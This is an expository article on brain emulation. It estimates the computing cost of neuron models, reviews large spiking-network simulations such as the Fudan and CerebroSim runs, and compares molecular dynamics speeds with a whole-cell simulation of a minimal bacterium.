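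A more detailed neuron model can nonetheless make recordings easier to fit. *BrainFuse* (2026) reports that networks of Hodgkin-Huxley neurons fitted recordings from *C. elegans* with lower error than networks of integrate-and-fire neurons, at every network depth and width tested. The networks were not wired like the worm's nervous system, so the result is stronger evidence that the equations are flexible than that they describe real neurons accurately.

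### Replacing a neuron with a network

A simulation that only has to reproduce a neuron's output spikes may not need to calculate what happens inside the cell. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) took a detailed model of a large pyramidal cell from layer 5 of rat cortex and stimulated it with random spikes at 1,278 synapses. They then trained artificial networks to substitute for the model by predicting its output, millisecond by millisecond, from the input alone.

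Good predictions required a network of five to eight layers. One with seven layers, each 128 units wide, used the past 153 milliseconds of input and scored 0.991 on a measure of how well it separates milliseconds with a spike from those without, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This score makes the network look slightly better than it is, because spikes are rare. A neuron that fires once a second is silent for 999 milliseconds out of 1,000, so even a false alarm rate of 1% would add about ten false spikes for each real one. The threshold for predicting a spike must therefore be strict, and the network will miss some real ones. A test on single cells cannot show how such errors would build up if millions of these networks were connected in place of neurons.

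Many people took the number of layers as evidence that a neuron is itself a deep network, and that simple estimates of the brain's computing power are therefore too low. Much of the depth comes from NMDA receptors, whose response depends on the local voltage. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed them, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. The released version of Neulite supports only synapses whose effect rises and fades in a fixed way, regardless of voltage, and its dendrites have few active channels. If the Fugaku run used the same synapses, a much smaller model could probably have predicted its neurons' spikes.

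The depth needed also depends on the type of network used to imitate the cell. The networks of Beniaguev and colleagues have no memory, so they must reprocess the last 153 milliseconds of input for every new millisecond. Spieler and colleagues designed the Expressive Leaky Memory neuron, a unit with slowly fading internal memories, and matched the same cell with fewer than ten thousand trained parameters. The cell is therefore more complex than a point neuron, but reproducing its behavior doesn't require a seven-layer network.

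The table compares rough compute requirements. The figure for the seven-layer model assumes about ten million weights, and the figures for both learned models assume two FLOP per weight per millisecond.

| Way of calculating one neuron | FLOP per simulated second |
|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire, 0.1 ms steps | $4 \times 10^4$ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | $10^6$ |
| Expressive Leaky Memory neuron | $2 \times 10^7$ |
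| 639 compartments at the Hodgkin-Huxley rate | $8 \times 10^8$ |
| Seven-layer network | $2 \times 10^{10}$ |
| Neuron in the Fugaku run | $3 \times 10^{10}$ |

The seven-layer network takes more arithmetic operations than the compartments it replaces, but it can still run faster because the operations are large matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do at close to full speed. At $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, one chip could in principle run 50,000 of these networks in real time. Fugaku simulated 9 million neurons 32 times slower than real time, which is equivalent to about 280,000 neurons in real time. Six chips would nominally match that, though in practice it would take perhaps twenty.

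That comparison holds only if the neurons share their weights, so that the chip can load the ten million weights once and apply them to thousands of cells. If every neuron had its own weights, the chip would have to fetch 20 megabytes per neuron every millisecond. At three terabytes per second, it could keep up with only about 150 neurons. A brain copy with individual neurons would therefore again be limited by memory bandwidth, although the smaller model of Spieler and colleagues would ease the problem considerably.

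Learning is also hard to simulate with the substitute, which was trained on a neuron whose synapses have fixed strengths. Learning changes those strengths, and with them the neuron's response, so the substitute would need training beforehand on a range of strengths. A compartment model needs only a new value for each synapse that changes.

### A learned visual cortex

Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained a model on the activity of many thousands of neurons at once, rather than modelling neurons singly. They recorded about 900 minutes of activity from the visual cortex of eight mice watching films. The trained network takes a video and measurements of the mouse's behaviour, such as its eye movements, and predicts how each recorded neuron will respond. It could learn to predict neural responses in a new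 mouse from little extra data. It also predicted responses to kinds of stimulus missing from its training films, including moving noise patterns, which had been difficult for earlier models of this sort.

New pictures are a fairly mild test, though, because the mice stay in the same condition as when Wang and colleagues recorded them. The data include no mice with a damaged cortex or mice given an unfamiliar drug, so there is little reason to trust predictions about either. The recordings also track calcium, which rises and falls much more slowly than voltage, so they lose the exact timing of spikes.

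The network's most important limit is that the predicted activity of one neuron has no effect on the others, because the network calculates the features of a scene once and derives every neuron's response from them. Deleting a neuron from the model therefore removes only that neuron's output. In the Fugaku simulation, deleting a neuron removes its spikes from thousands of targets, and the effects spread from there along connections that the program chose at random.

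## Human-scale networks of simplified neurons

The mouse cortex simulated on Fugaku had 9 million neurons with hundreds of compartments each. Simulations have reached the 86 billion neurons of a human brain only by using far simpler neurons, usually with far fewer synapses than real ones.

In 2005, Izhikevich used 27 ordinary processors to simulate a human-scale network of $10^{11}$ neurons and almost $10^{15}$ synapses. The network represented a sheet of cortex 30 centimetres square and parts of the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex. In a statement reproduced in *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*, he reports that one simulated second took 50 days, a slowdown factor of about 4.3 million (Sandberg and Bostrom give 4.2 million).

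Memory was the main obstacle. Even at one byte per synapse, $10^{15}$ synapses need 1,000 terabytes, thousands of times more than a small cluster had in 2005. Izhikevich's program therefore regenerated a neuron's connections each time the neuron fired, instead of storing them. The network produced alpha and gamma rhythms, which also occur in real brains.

### Seven runs

*Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) collects figures for many of the runs that followed. The table adds Izhikevich's run and the most recent one.

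| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Time step | Machine | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | almost 1,000 trillion | 10,000 | not given | 27 processors | 4.3 million |
| IBM, cat scale, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.9 trillion | 5,500 | 0.1 ms | 147,456 processors | about 12,000 |
| IBM Compass, 2012 | 65 billion | 16 trillion | 250 | 1 ms | Blue Gene/Q | 388 |
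| K computer, 2013 | 1.9 billion | 11 trillion | 6,000 | 0.1 ms | 82,944 nodes | 2,481 |
| K computer, cerebellum only, 2020 | 68 billion | not given | not given | 0.1 ms | 82,944 nodes | 416 |
| Fudan University, 2022 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 560 | 1 ms | 14,012 graphics processors | 65 to 119 |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 1,200 | probably 0.1 ms | 18,432 nodes | not given |

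The neuron count is a poor guide to the size of these simulations. Izhikevich's network had only slightly more neurons than Fudan's but about twenty times as many synapses. About 69 billion of a human brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are tiny cells with few inputs, so they add little computation despite their number.

The slowdown factors aren't directly comparable either, because the time steps and firing rates differ. IBM reported that its cat-scale run was 643 times slower than real time per hertz of average firing rate. The neurons fired an average of 19.1 times a second, so the run was about 12,000 times slower than real time.

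The K computer's 2013 run mainly tested the machine and the program NEST. The simulated neurons were connected at random, and simulating one second of their activity took 41 minutes. Dice Insights (2013) quoted the team's leader, Markus Diesmann, as saying that the network was 1% of the brain's, so exascale computers, which perform $10^{18}$ FLOP/s, would be able to simulate the whole brain. He hoped these computers would be available within a decade.

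Such computers now exist, and Diesmann's forecast has come true for neurons but not for synapses. The 1% must refer to synapses, since 11 trillion is about 1% of $10^{15}$. CerebroSim has reached a tenth of $10^{15}$. The part of the machine it used is nominally about 200 times as fast as the K computer but has only eight times the memory. CerebroSim's model would fit into a quarter of that memory, so the memory could have held perhaps 400 trillion synapses, still less than half of the $10^{15}$ Diesmann had in mind.

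### A model of one man's brain scan

The Fudan group based its simulation on magnetic resonance scans of Jianfeng Feng, one of its leaders. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) divides his brain into 23,863 cubes, or voxels, three millimetres wide. The model puts more neurons in voxels with more grey matter, with about 830,000 in an average voxel of cortex. A second kind of scan, which follows the diffusion of water along nerve fibres, gives the probability that neurons in one voxel connect to neurons in another.

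Only 0.72% of the voxel pairs have a connection, so the scan provides around four million connection values. The program has to draw tens of trillions of synapses from them, or millions per value. The scan also can't show which way a fibre carries signals.

The neurons are leaky integrate-and-fire cells. Simulating one second took 65 seconds when they fired about 7 times a second, 78.8 seconds at 15 and 118.8 seconds at 30. Extrapolating to a firing rate of zero gives about 50 seconds, so most of the 65 seconds went on work that doesn't depend on the firing rate. That time didn't go on arithmetic for spikes, since Lu and colleagues report that the graphics processors delivered spikes at 2 to 3 billion FLOP/s, while each has a nominal speed of about 9,000 billion FLOP/s.

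The wiring also affects the speed. In a test with 15 billion neurons, the group compared the brain's wiring with an artificial layout in which each voxel connects to only two others. The artificial network ran much faster because each processor had to send its spikes to at most two others. The group sped up the realistic network by giving each processor neurons that communicate a lot with one another, which cut the heaviest traffic between any two processors by up to half.

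The model is fast partly because it omits transmission delays and learning and uses a time step ten times longer than usual. In a test by Lu and colleagues, this step produced voltage errors of about 5% after one simulated second, compared with a step a thousand times shorter, and the errors grew in longer runs. The timed run lasted four simulated seconds. At a slowdown factor of 65, simulating twenty years of experience would take 1,300 years.

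### Three methods in CerebroSim

Feng and colleagues at Sun Yat-sen University also built their network from brain scans and used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, but included transmission delays. They ran it on LineShine, an exascale supercomputer in Shenzhen. Each of the 18,432 nodes ran 16 processes, and each process simulated about 290,000 neurons.

The first problem was how to send the spikes. Each process has little data to send after a time step. If its neurons fire three times a second and the step is 0.1 ms, around 90 of them fire in one step, and their identity numbers take up about 350 bytes at four bytes each. The average message in CerebroSim is 357 bytes, close to this estimate.

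Network links are inefficient with messages this small. Every packet needs some preparation and addressing, however little it contains, and links usually approach full speed only with packets of 4 to 8 kilobytes. A 357-byte message carries 4.4% as much data as an 8-kilobyte one. The average process also has to reach about 19,000 others. If every process sent a separate message to each of its recipients, each step would require over five billion small messages.

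Many programs get round this by sending every spike to every process. In CerebroSim each process would then receive about 100 megabytes per step and throw most of it away. Feng and colleagues use the following method instead:

1. The program arranges the processes in a virtual three-dimensional grid, and a message travels to its destination in a few hops along fixed routes. If the grid were a cube with full connections along each row, a process would need to communicate with only about 200 neighbours.
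2. At each hop, the program packs messages going to the same next neighbour into one large packet. The receiving process unpacks it, keeps the spikes it needs and regroups the rest.
3. Spikes that must arrive in the current step go first.
4. When there is capacity left, the program sends spikes that are not due until later steps. The receiving neurons still get them at the correct simulated time.

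The last step relies on the model's transmission delays, which average 76 time steps. This gives the network plenty of time to deliver a spike while the processors do other calculations. The time step is probably 0.1 ms, since that would make the average delay 7.6 ms, which is plausible for a brain. A 1 ms step would make it 76 ms, which is very slow. The method made the whole program 59% to 262% faster than standard broadcasts did.

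The second method prevents conflicts when several threads deliver spikes at once. Suppose a neuron's input is 5 and two threads want to add 1 and 2 to it. Both read 5, the first writes 6, the second writes 7, and the first spike is lost. Programmers normally prevent this by making one thread wait for the other, which takes time. CerebroSim instead gives each thread its own share of the receiving neurons before the run starts. All threads read the same list of spikes, but each handles only the synapses onto its own neurons, so no two threads write to the same place. While a thread adds one synapse's weight, it fetches the next synapse from memory, which reduces the time it spends waiting for data. Fetching further ahead slowed the program down because it brought in many synapses that weren't needed.

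The third method reduces memory. CerebroSim first shortens its index of synapses by leaving out neurons that have no targets on a given process. In a test on 144 nodes with 0.78% of the brain's regions, this cut memory use to 65% of its previous level. Feng and colleagues then stopped storing the synapses, as Izhikevich had done. When a neuron fires, the program combines the neuron's identity number with other fixed information to seed a random number generator. The same seed always gives the same numbers, so the program can generate the same targets, weights and delays each time and discard them after use. Memory use fell to 21.8%.

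### How efficient the run was

CerebroSim sustained $24.44 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP/s. A LineShine node has a nominal speed of $120.6 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP/s, so the program used

$$\frac{24.44 \times 10^{15}}{18{,}432 \times 120.6 \times 10^{12}} \approx 1.1\%$$

of the machine's arithmetic capacity, even less than the Fugaku run. Memory limits the delivery of spikes here too, so regenerating synapses makes sense: it uses arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle to save memory, which is scarcer. Feng and colleagues even wrote their random number generator for the circuits that normally multiply matrices.

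CerebroSim makes good use of additional nodes. Going from 4,608 nodes to 18,432 with the whole brain gave 94% of the ideal speedup. The microcircuit simulation slowed down when Schöfmann and colleagues added processors, but each core had only about 13 neurons. In CerebroSim each core has about 7,700, and their calculations take long enough for most of the communication to happen at the same time. With half a brain on all 18,432 nodes, efficiency fell to 71% because the calculations no longer overlapped with enough of the communication.

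It is harder to tell how slowly the simulated brain runs, because Feng and colleagues do not state how much biological time the simulation covered. The calculations in the main part of the run took between 2,867 and 2,930 seconds. At the sustained rate, the run performed about $8 \times 10^8$ FLOP per neuron. If each update took 40 FLOP, the upper end of the range given earlier for an integrate-and-fire neuron, the run would cover more than half an hour of simulated time, and the brain would run close to real time. If random background input and other overheads raised this to 4,000 FLOP per update, the run would cover 20 seconds, and the brain would run about 140 times slower than real time.

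Izhikevich's run used 27 processors for 50 days. As a rough comparison, if that work were spread perfectly over CerebroSim's 11.2 million cores, one simulated second would take about ten seconds, even with ten times as many synapses. Much of the progress since 2005 has therefore come from using hundreds of thousands of times more processors. Coordinating them is still an achievement, because exchanging small messages could easily have cancelled the gain.

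### Stored and regenerated synapses

Sandberg and Bostrom called Izhikevich's model "rather ill suited for brain emulation" because it generated its connections as the simulation ran. A random number generator can recreate wiring it generated before, but not the wiring of a particular person's brain. The objection applies equally to CerebroSim's third method.

A random seed holds far less information than a list of real connections. Identifying one target among 86 billion neurons takes about 36 bits, so listing a neuron's 1,160 targets takes about 42,000. A 64-bit seed can produce at most $2^{64}$ of the $2^{42{,}000}$ possible lists, so there is practically no chance that any of them matches a particular neuron in a particular person. For 100 trillion synapses, the targets alone would take up about 450 terabytes. Real wiring has regularities that would allow some compression, but a person's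 memories presumably depend on details that no general rule predicts.

Learning is also a problem for regeneration, as it was for the microcircuit. A program could store the changed synapses and regenerate the rest, but after years of learning, most of a brain's synapses may have changed, and storing them would take about as much memory as the full table that regeneration was meant to avoid. Regeneration therefore suits studies of typical activity in a network with fixed synapses, but it is nearly useless for a copy of a person or for a general intelligence that has to learn.

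The full CerebroSim run may not have needed this method. Feng and colleagues measured the saving only in the small test, and LineShine probably has enough memory without it. Its 18,432 nodes have 576 gigabytes each, or about 106 bytes per synapse, and a synapse's target, weight and delay should fit into 10 or 20 bytes. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that storing a random network takes as much memory as storing a scanned one of the same size. So if the run stored its synapses, it is much better evidence that a computer could hold a real brain's wiring.

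It is similarly unclear whether the Fudan run stored each synapse individually. Lu and colleagues describe tables that list the source, type and weight of each synapse, but Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, write that the Fudan program does not store individual synapses. A full table would have been hard to fit in memory. The graphics processors had 224 terabytes in total, or 4.7 bytes for each of the 47.8 trillion synapses, and identifying the sending neuron would use nearly all of that.

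The number of synapses may explain this. The model has 16.33 billion cortical neurons with 1,000 inputs each and 68.98 billion cerebellar neurons with 100 each. With the smaller regions included, the total is 23.9 trillion connections, exactly half the published figure. The group may have counted each connection twice, perhaps because a spike acts through two types of receptor, one fast and one slow. If so, each connection would have 9.4 bytes, just about enough for a stored table.

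These models draw their synapses at random, even the ones they store. Neither program contains the wiring of anyone's brain, because no scanner can image it in a living person. CerebroSim also leaves out learning. Feng and colleagues say there isn't enough biological evidence to set the parameters for learning across a whole brain.

### Across thousands of graphics processors

Golosio and colleagues are working on a version of NEST for graphics processors that stores every synapse. Each processor builds its own part of the network without exchanging messages with the others. If a neuron on one processor has targets on another, the second processor keeps a stand-in for it with a list of the local targets. When the neuron fires, the first processor sends a single number that identifies the stand-in, which then passes the spike on to perhaps hundreds of neurons. The traffic therefore depends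 on how many other processors hold the neuron's targets, and hardly at all on how many synapses it has there.

Building the network on the graphics processors also saves setup time, which isn't included in a slowdown factor. The group tested a model of 32 areas of macaque visual cortex, with 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses, on 32 graphics processors. The older program took 686 seconds to build the network, and the new one takes 55. Each simulated second then takes about 15 seconds to run, so for a short simulation, building the network used to take longer than running it.

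The largest actual runs used 1,024 graphics processors and had about 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses. For larger networks, four processors each built their share of the network as if thousands of others were present, to measure the memory and time this took. The paper concludes that JUPITER, the exascale machine in Jülich, could hold 20 billion neurons and $10^{14}$ synapses, roughly the size of a human cortex. These construction tests don't show how fast the network would run, because the processors exchange no spikes.

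That network would have as many synapses as CerebroSim's but less than a quarter as many neurons. Its 5,000 synapses per neuron would make it the more realistic model of cortex. Diesmann, who is part of this work, is preparing a simulation of that size on JUPITER.

### The quarrel over the cat

Scientists disagreed about what such numbers prove as early as 2009, when IBM announced its cat-scale simulation. Henry Markram, whose Blue Brain Project used an IBM supercomputer, wrote to the company's chief technology officer, with copies to journalists, and called the announcement a scam. His main complaint was that IBM had simulated neurons as points, without dendrites or ion channels.

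IBM stood by its work. Its researchers had a reasonable defence, because their paper claimed only that the simulation exceeded a cat's cortex in numbers of neurons and synapses, which it did. But IBM must have expected the term "cat-scale" to make people think of something that behaves like a cat.

Markram's objection would also rule out all or nearly all of the other runs in the table. It assumes that the missing detail matters, which neither he nor anyone else has established for a whole brain. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung discusses the letter in Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* and thinks it cast doubt on the whole enterprise. If each neuron's mix of ion channels makes it unique in principle, Markram's own models are open to the same objection, because they reuse a limited set of cell types.

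The synapses in the cat-scale run could learn, while those in its successors, the Fudan model and CerebroSim, are fixed, so models with more neurons have sometimes been less capable in this respect.

The Fudan group offers the most direct evidence that its model resembles a brain. It adjusted the strengths of the synapses until the simulated activity followed the blood-oxygen signal from the scanner, and Lu and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.93 at rest. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the method keeps adjusting the model to the same signal used to judge it. In a second, fairer test, they fed the signal from Feng's primary visual cortex into the model while he rated pictures, and left the other regions as they had been at rest. The model did only moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.53 across the brain and 0.35 in the brainstem.

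Neither result depends on having 86 billion neurons. The group fitted a network of 200 million neurons with 100 synapses each, then drew the parameters of the full model from the same distributions. They note that larger networks built this way reproduce the scanner's signal just as consistently. The scanner averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons for most of a second, so a human-sized network and one 430 times smaller probably produce indistinguishable signals.

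There is even less to compare CerebroSim with. Feng and colleagues show the spikes of 5,638 neurons in a normal and an epileptic version of the model. The neurons fire more irregularly in the epileptic version. They acknowledge that the output of such simulations does not yet match brain scans well, and suggest that better models of how neural activity changes blood flow would help.

Zanichelli and colleagues list three requirements for an emulation: recordings of a brain's activity, a map of its structure, and a working model with a body. The human-scale simulations have made progress on part of the third by showing that a computer can update tens of billions of simple neurons and deliver their spikes at a tolerable speed. This was in serious doubt when Izhikevich's simulation took 50 days to compute one second of activity.

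Diesmann maintains that large networks can do things that small ones can't. He may well be right, but nobody has shown it with a human-scale simulation. One test would be to give the same task to a model with 20 billion neurons and a version with 200 million, and see whether the smaller one fails. The task would have to involve learning or behaviour, since the scanner's signal looks much the same at either size.

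## A single cell, molecule by molecule

Human-scale brain simulations reduce each neuron to little more than a voltage. A program could instead simulate every atom in a neuron, so that channels, voltages and spikes emerge from the physics. This would require hardly any theory of how neurons work, but the fastest machines would take more than 25 years to simulate one second of the neuron's activity.

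### Steps of a femtosecond

The standard method for simulating atoms is molecular dynamics. The program gives every atom a position and a velocity. Chemical bonds act roughly like springs, and atoms without a bond between them attract or repel each other depending on their distance and electric charge. At each step, the program adds up the forces on every atom and moves it according to Newton's second law. One common recipe is

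$$r(t+dt) = 2\,r(t) - r(t-dt) + dt^2\,\frac{F(t)}{m},$$

where $r$ is the atom's position, $m$ its mass and $F$ the total force on it.

The time step must be much shorter than the period of the fastest vibration. A hydrogen atom bonded to carbon vibrates about once every 10 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is $10^{-15}$ seconds), so modellers usually choose a step of about one femtosecond. *Ultra-fast Vapor Generation by a Graphene Nano-ratchet* (2017) compared several step lengths in one such simulation and found that steps shorter than this changed the results little.

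One simulated second therefore takes $10^{15}$ steps, one after another. If a computer needs one microsecond for each, the slowdown factor is

$$\frac{\tau}{dt} = \frac{10^{-6}}{10^{-15}} = 10^9,$$

and the simulated second takes $10^9$ seconds, or about 32 years. As in the brain simulations, extra processors help only if they shorten each step.

A microsecond per step is close to the fastest that anyone has achieved. Anton 3 is a supercomputer that D. E. Shaw Research designed for molecular dynamics. Its makers, Shaw and Moraes, report in *Anton 3* that a 512-node version simulates a million atoms at 100 microseconds of biological time per day. The table compares this with speeds from *Breaking the mold* (Perez, Thompson and colleagues, 2024), *Scaling Molecular Dynamics with ab initio Accuracy to 149 Nanoseconds per Day* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) and *Wisevolve Potential Engine* (2026).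 The last row assumes a step of one femtosecond.

| Machine | What it simulated | Simulated time per day | Clock time for one simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anton 3, 512 nodes | 1 million atoms of biological molecules | 100 microseconds | 27 years |
| Cerebras wafer-scale chip | 200,000 atoms of tantalum | about 100 microseconds | 28 years |
| Frontier, an exascale supercomputer | Small pieces of metal | under 0.3 microseconds | over 9,000 years |
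| Fugaku, 12,000 nodes | Atoms with near-quantum accuracy | 149 nanoseconds | 18,000 years |
| One RTX 5090 graphics card | 15.1 million atoms of silicon | 0.8 nanoseconds | 3.4 million years |

Frontier could perform about 25 trillion atom updates per second when simulating trillions of atoms, a hundred times as many as the Cerebras chip. But it has to pass data between thousands of processors at every step, and even one of its processors, simulating a small system alone, is hundreds of times slower per step than the Cerebras chip. Perez and colleagues explain that simulation speed kept pace with processor clock speeds until about 2005. After that, more processors allowed simulations of larger systems but hardly any of longer periods.

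The Cerebras chip is a single piece of silicon about 21 centimetres square, with 850,000 cores that each have their own memory. It ran 700,000 simulation steps per second with one core per atom, 1,144,000 with four and 1,020,000 with five. Quadrupling the cores per atom therefore made the simulation only 63% faster. The test was also favourable, because metal atoms interact only with close neighbours, while biological molecules also exert electric forces over long distances.

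Faster chips will reduce the 27 years, but probably slowly. *The Specialized High-Performance Network on Anton 3* (2022) notes that communication between chips is improving more slowly than calculation within them. Even a machine ten times faster than Anton 3 would need almost three years per simulated second.

### What a millisecond of atoms can tell

Ion channels typically take between a tenth of a millisecond and several milliseconds to open or close. At 100 microseconds per day, simulating a millisecond takes ten days, so researchers can now simulate a single channel opening or closing. The first protein simulation, in 1977, covered 8.8 picoseconds, according to *From Byte to Bench to Bedside* (2023), and the first Anton reached about a millisecond in 2009. When D. E. Shaw Research later simulated a potassium channel closing, it applied a voltage far stronger than a cell's to make the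 channel close sooner.

Access is still limited, though the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center offers biomedical researchers free time on an Anton 3. *NOW OPEN* (Madrid, 2025) gives the machine's speed as microseconds per day for systems of several million atoms. At five microseconds a day, simulating a millisecond would take more than six months.

There are several ways around the short time step, but each has a drawback. Modellers can combine atoms into larger grains, which extends the simulated time more than a hundredfold, according to *Multi-Scale Molecular Dynamics Simulations* (2024). On a machine like Anton 3, a simulated second would then take around three months. They can also push molecules out of stable shapes artificially, but Perez and colleagues point out that this distorts the natural sequence of events. *Transferable Generative Models Bridge Femtosecond to Nanosecond Time-Step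 Molecular Dynamics* (Olsson, Schreiner and Viguera Diez, 2025) describes a newer approach, which is to train a model to take much longer steps. With nanosecond steps, a simulated second would need only $10^9$ steps. If each took a millisecond of clock time, a reasonable guess for a neural network, the simulation would take 12 days. However, the model would have to stay accurate through a billion steps, and it would no longer calculate the atomic motions in between.

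The practical use of molecular dynamics in brain simulation is to measure how individual parts behave. If a simulation shows how often a channel opens at a given voltage, a compartment model can use that rate without simulating the atoms. The roadmap's estimate of $10^{43}$ FLOP/s comes from applying molecular dynamics to the whole brain.

### A bacterium with 493 genes

The most complete simulation of a living cell tracks molecules rather than individual atoms. It models JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium that the J. Craig Venter Institute stripped down to 493 genes, little more than it needs to live and divide. The cell is about 400 nanometres across and doubles every 105 minutes. An atom-level simulation would have to track several billion atoms, and if each femtosecond step took one microsecond to compute, simulating a full cell cycle would take 200,000 years.

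Zaida Luthey-Schulten's group at the University of Illinois published a first three-dimensional whole-cell model in 2022. It covered about 20 minutes of the cell's life. To simulate a full cell cycle, the group had to treat the cell as a well-stirred liquid, in which any molecule can meet any other at any moment. According to the review *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering*, existing annotations or experiments supported 98% of the reactions in the metabolic network, but the functions of 30 essential genes were unknown.

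Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, extended the spatial model to the full cycle, including growth and division. They combined four methods, which Plenty of Room's *Have you ever wanted to simulate a whole cell* and ScienceBlog's *Scientists Simulate an Entire Living Cell Growing and Dividing in 4D* describe:

| Process | What the program keeps track of | Method |
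|---|---|---|
| Making proteins, breaking down RNA | Single molecules and their positions | Molecules hop at random between cubes 10 nanometres wide and can react with others in the same cube |
| Copying genes into RNA, supplying transfer RNA | Numbers of molecules, without positions | Random events change the counts one at a time |
| Metabolism, such as breaking down sugar and making lipids | Average concentrations | Ordinary differential equations |
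| Movement and copying of the chromosome | The shape of a long chain | Brownian dynamics, with forces and random kicks on each link |

The methods regularly exchange results. Metabolism supplies the building blocks for DNA, for example, so a shortage slows the copying of the chromosome.

The usual rule is to simulate scarce molecules as random events and abundant ones with equations, as *Spatially resolved reaction–diffusion modeling reveals effects of intracellular spatial heterogeneity* does for yeast. If a cell has $n$ molecules of some kind on average, and they come and go independently, the number typically varies by about $\sqrt{n}$. This variation is 0.1% for a million molecules, so an average is accurate enough, but it is 50% for four molecules. A gene may have only one or two RNA copies at a time, or none.

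The savings come mainly from the longer time step. In the grid of cubes, a molecule moves to a particular neighbouring cube during one step with probability

$$p = \frac{D\,dt}{\lambda^2},$$

where $D$ measures how quickly it diffuses and $\lambda$ is the width of a cube. There are six neighbours, so $6p$ cannot exceed 1. For a protein with $D$ = 1 square micrometre per second and cubes of 10 nanometres, $dt$ can be up to 17 microseconds, more than ten billion times longer than a femtosecond. The program doesn't need to follow the vibrations and collisions in between, because their combined effect is the random hopping.

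The chromosome was harder to simulate. *Dynamics of chromosome organization in a minimal bacterial cell*, which describes an earlier model, represented its 543,000 base pairs as a chain of about 54,000 links, each 10 base pairs long. Yates (2026) reports in *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* that copying the chromosome nearly doubled the simulation's running time until the team gave it its own graphics processor and used a second processor for everything else. Each run then took four to six days, 55 to 80 times as long as a real cell cycle. The group's institute, QCB, reports that 50 runs took 15,000 GPU-hours, or 300 per cell cycle. At $2 to $3 per GPU-hour, one cycle costs $600 to $900.

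### How well the simulated cell matches the real one

The average doubling time of the 50 simulated cells was within two minutes of the real cells' 105 minutes. The model also reproduced the number of ribosomes (the machines that make proteins), the lifetimes of RNA molecules, and the ratio of DNA near the point where copying of the chromosome starts to DNA near the point where it ends.

Some of this agreement may be built in, because Thornburg and colleagues used microscope images to constrain the cell's growth, and Yates writes that experiments repeatedly guided the work. Nobody knows how this bacterium separates its two chromosomes, so the program pushes them apart with an artificial force to help the simulated cells divide properly. The simulation also lacks polysomes, groups of ribosomes that read the same RNA at once, so it makes too little of some large proteins. According to Plenty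 of Room, the team had to fill gaps with data from other bacteria.

The earlier well-stirred model predicted a doubling time of 97 minutes. If the difference between the two models' predictions comes from adding space, ignoring the positions of molecules caused an error of about 8%. The group probably changed other things between the models, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that only some averages are safe to use.

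Other researchers are preparing the same cell for molecular dynamics. Stevens, Grünewald and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell*, describe how to assemble a whole-cell model from grains that each represent several atoms. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* reports a test of Bentopy, a program for packing molecules into such models, on a version of the cell only 200 nanometres wide, with 7,193 proteins. Halving the diameter made the computation more manageable. Building such a model is much easier than running it for 105 minutes of biological time.

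### From a bacterium to a neuron

The bacterium, a sphere 400 nanometres across, has a volume of about 0.03 cubic micrometres. A mouse brain holds roughly 70 million neurons in 440 cubic millimetres, which leaves perhaps 5,000 cubic micrometres for each neuron after subtracting other cells and fluid. A neuron therefore has about 150,000 times the volume of the bacterium.

If the computation grows in proportion to volume, simulating one neuron in the same way would take 300,000 graphics processors and still run up to 80 times slower than real time. Running it in real time would take about 26 million processors. The team's A100 processors have a nominal speed of about $2 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP/s each, so a real-time simulation would need $5 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP/s per neuron, or $4 \times 10^{31}$ for 86 billion neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom put their ninth level, which includes the locations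 of protein complexes, at $10^{30}$. The two estimates are closer than they look, because programs rarely use all of a processor's nominal speed and most human neurons are smaller than the average mouse neuron.

Comparing the two cells by volume also understates the difference. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, compared with 452 in the bacterium. A neuron has a nucleus, an internal skeleton along which motor proteins carry cargo, and thousands of synapses with different mixtures of proteins. Biologists do not yet know what every essential gene does even in this minimal cell, so a molecular model of a neuron would require far more guesses.

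A single synapse is a more realistic target. Most excitatory synapses in the cortex sit on spines, small bulges on the dendrites. A typical spine has a volume of around 0.1 cubic micrometres, about three times that of a minimal cell.

### Can the molecules be averaged away?

The main reason to think a brain simulation can leave out single molecules is that real brains work despite molecular noise. Molecules in a cell collide at random, and neurons replace most of their proteins within days or weeks. Yet people keep their memories for decades and recognize the same face every day. Brain function must therefore survive large changes in the exact positions and identities of the brain's molecules, so a simulation that gets average molecular behavior right should be good enough.

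For large numbers of molecules, the mathematics supports this. If a membrane has $N$ channels that open independently with probability $p$, the number of open channels varies relative to its average by

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}}.$$

With 10,000 channels and $p$ = 0.5, the number of open channels varies by 1%. But just before a spike, most sodium channels are closed. With 1,000 channels and $p$ = 0.01, about ten are open and the number varies by over 30%, so chance can make the spike come earlier or later.

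In a very thin axon, a single open sodium channel may be enough to start a spike. The channel passes a current of about 2 picoamperes, which changes the voltage by 10 millivolts if the axon has a resistance of 5 gigaohms. In a large cell body with a resistance of 100 megaohms, the same current changes the voltage by only 0.2 millivolts.

Averages alone are therefore not enough, but a simulation doesn't have to track every molecule. A compartment model can draw the number of open channels at random at each step, with the right average and variation. Generating the extra random numbers might double the computation. Individual spikes would differ from those in the original brain, but the original brain's spikes would also differ if the same moment could be repeated.

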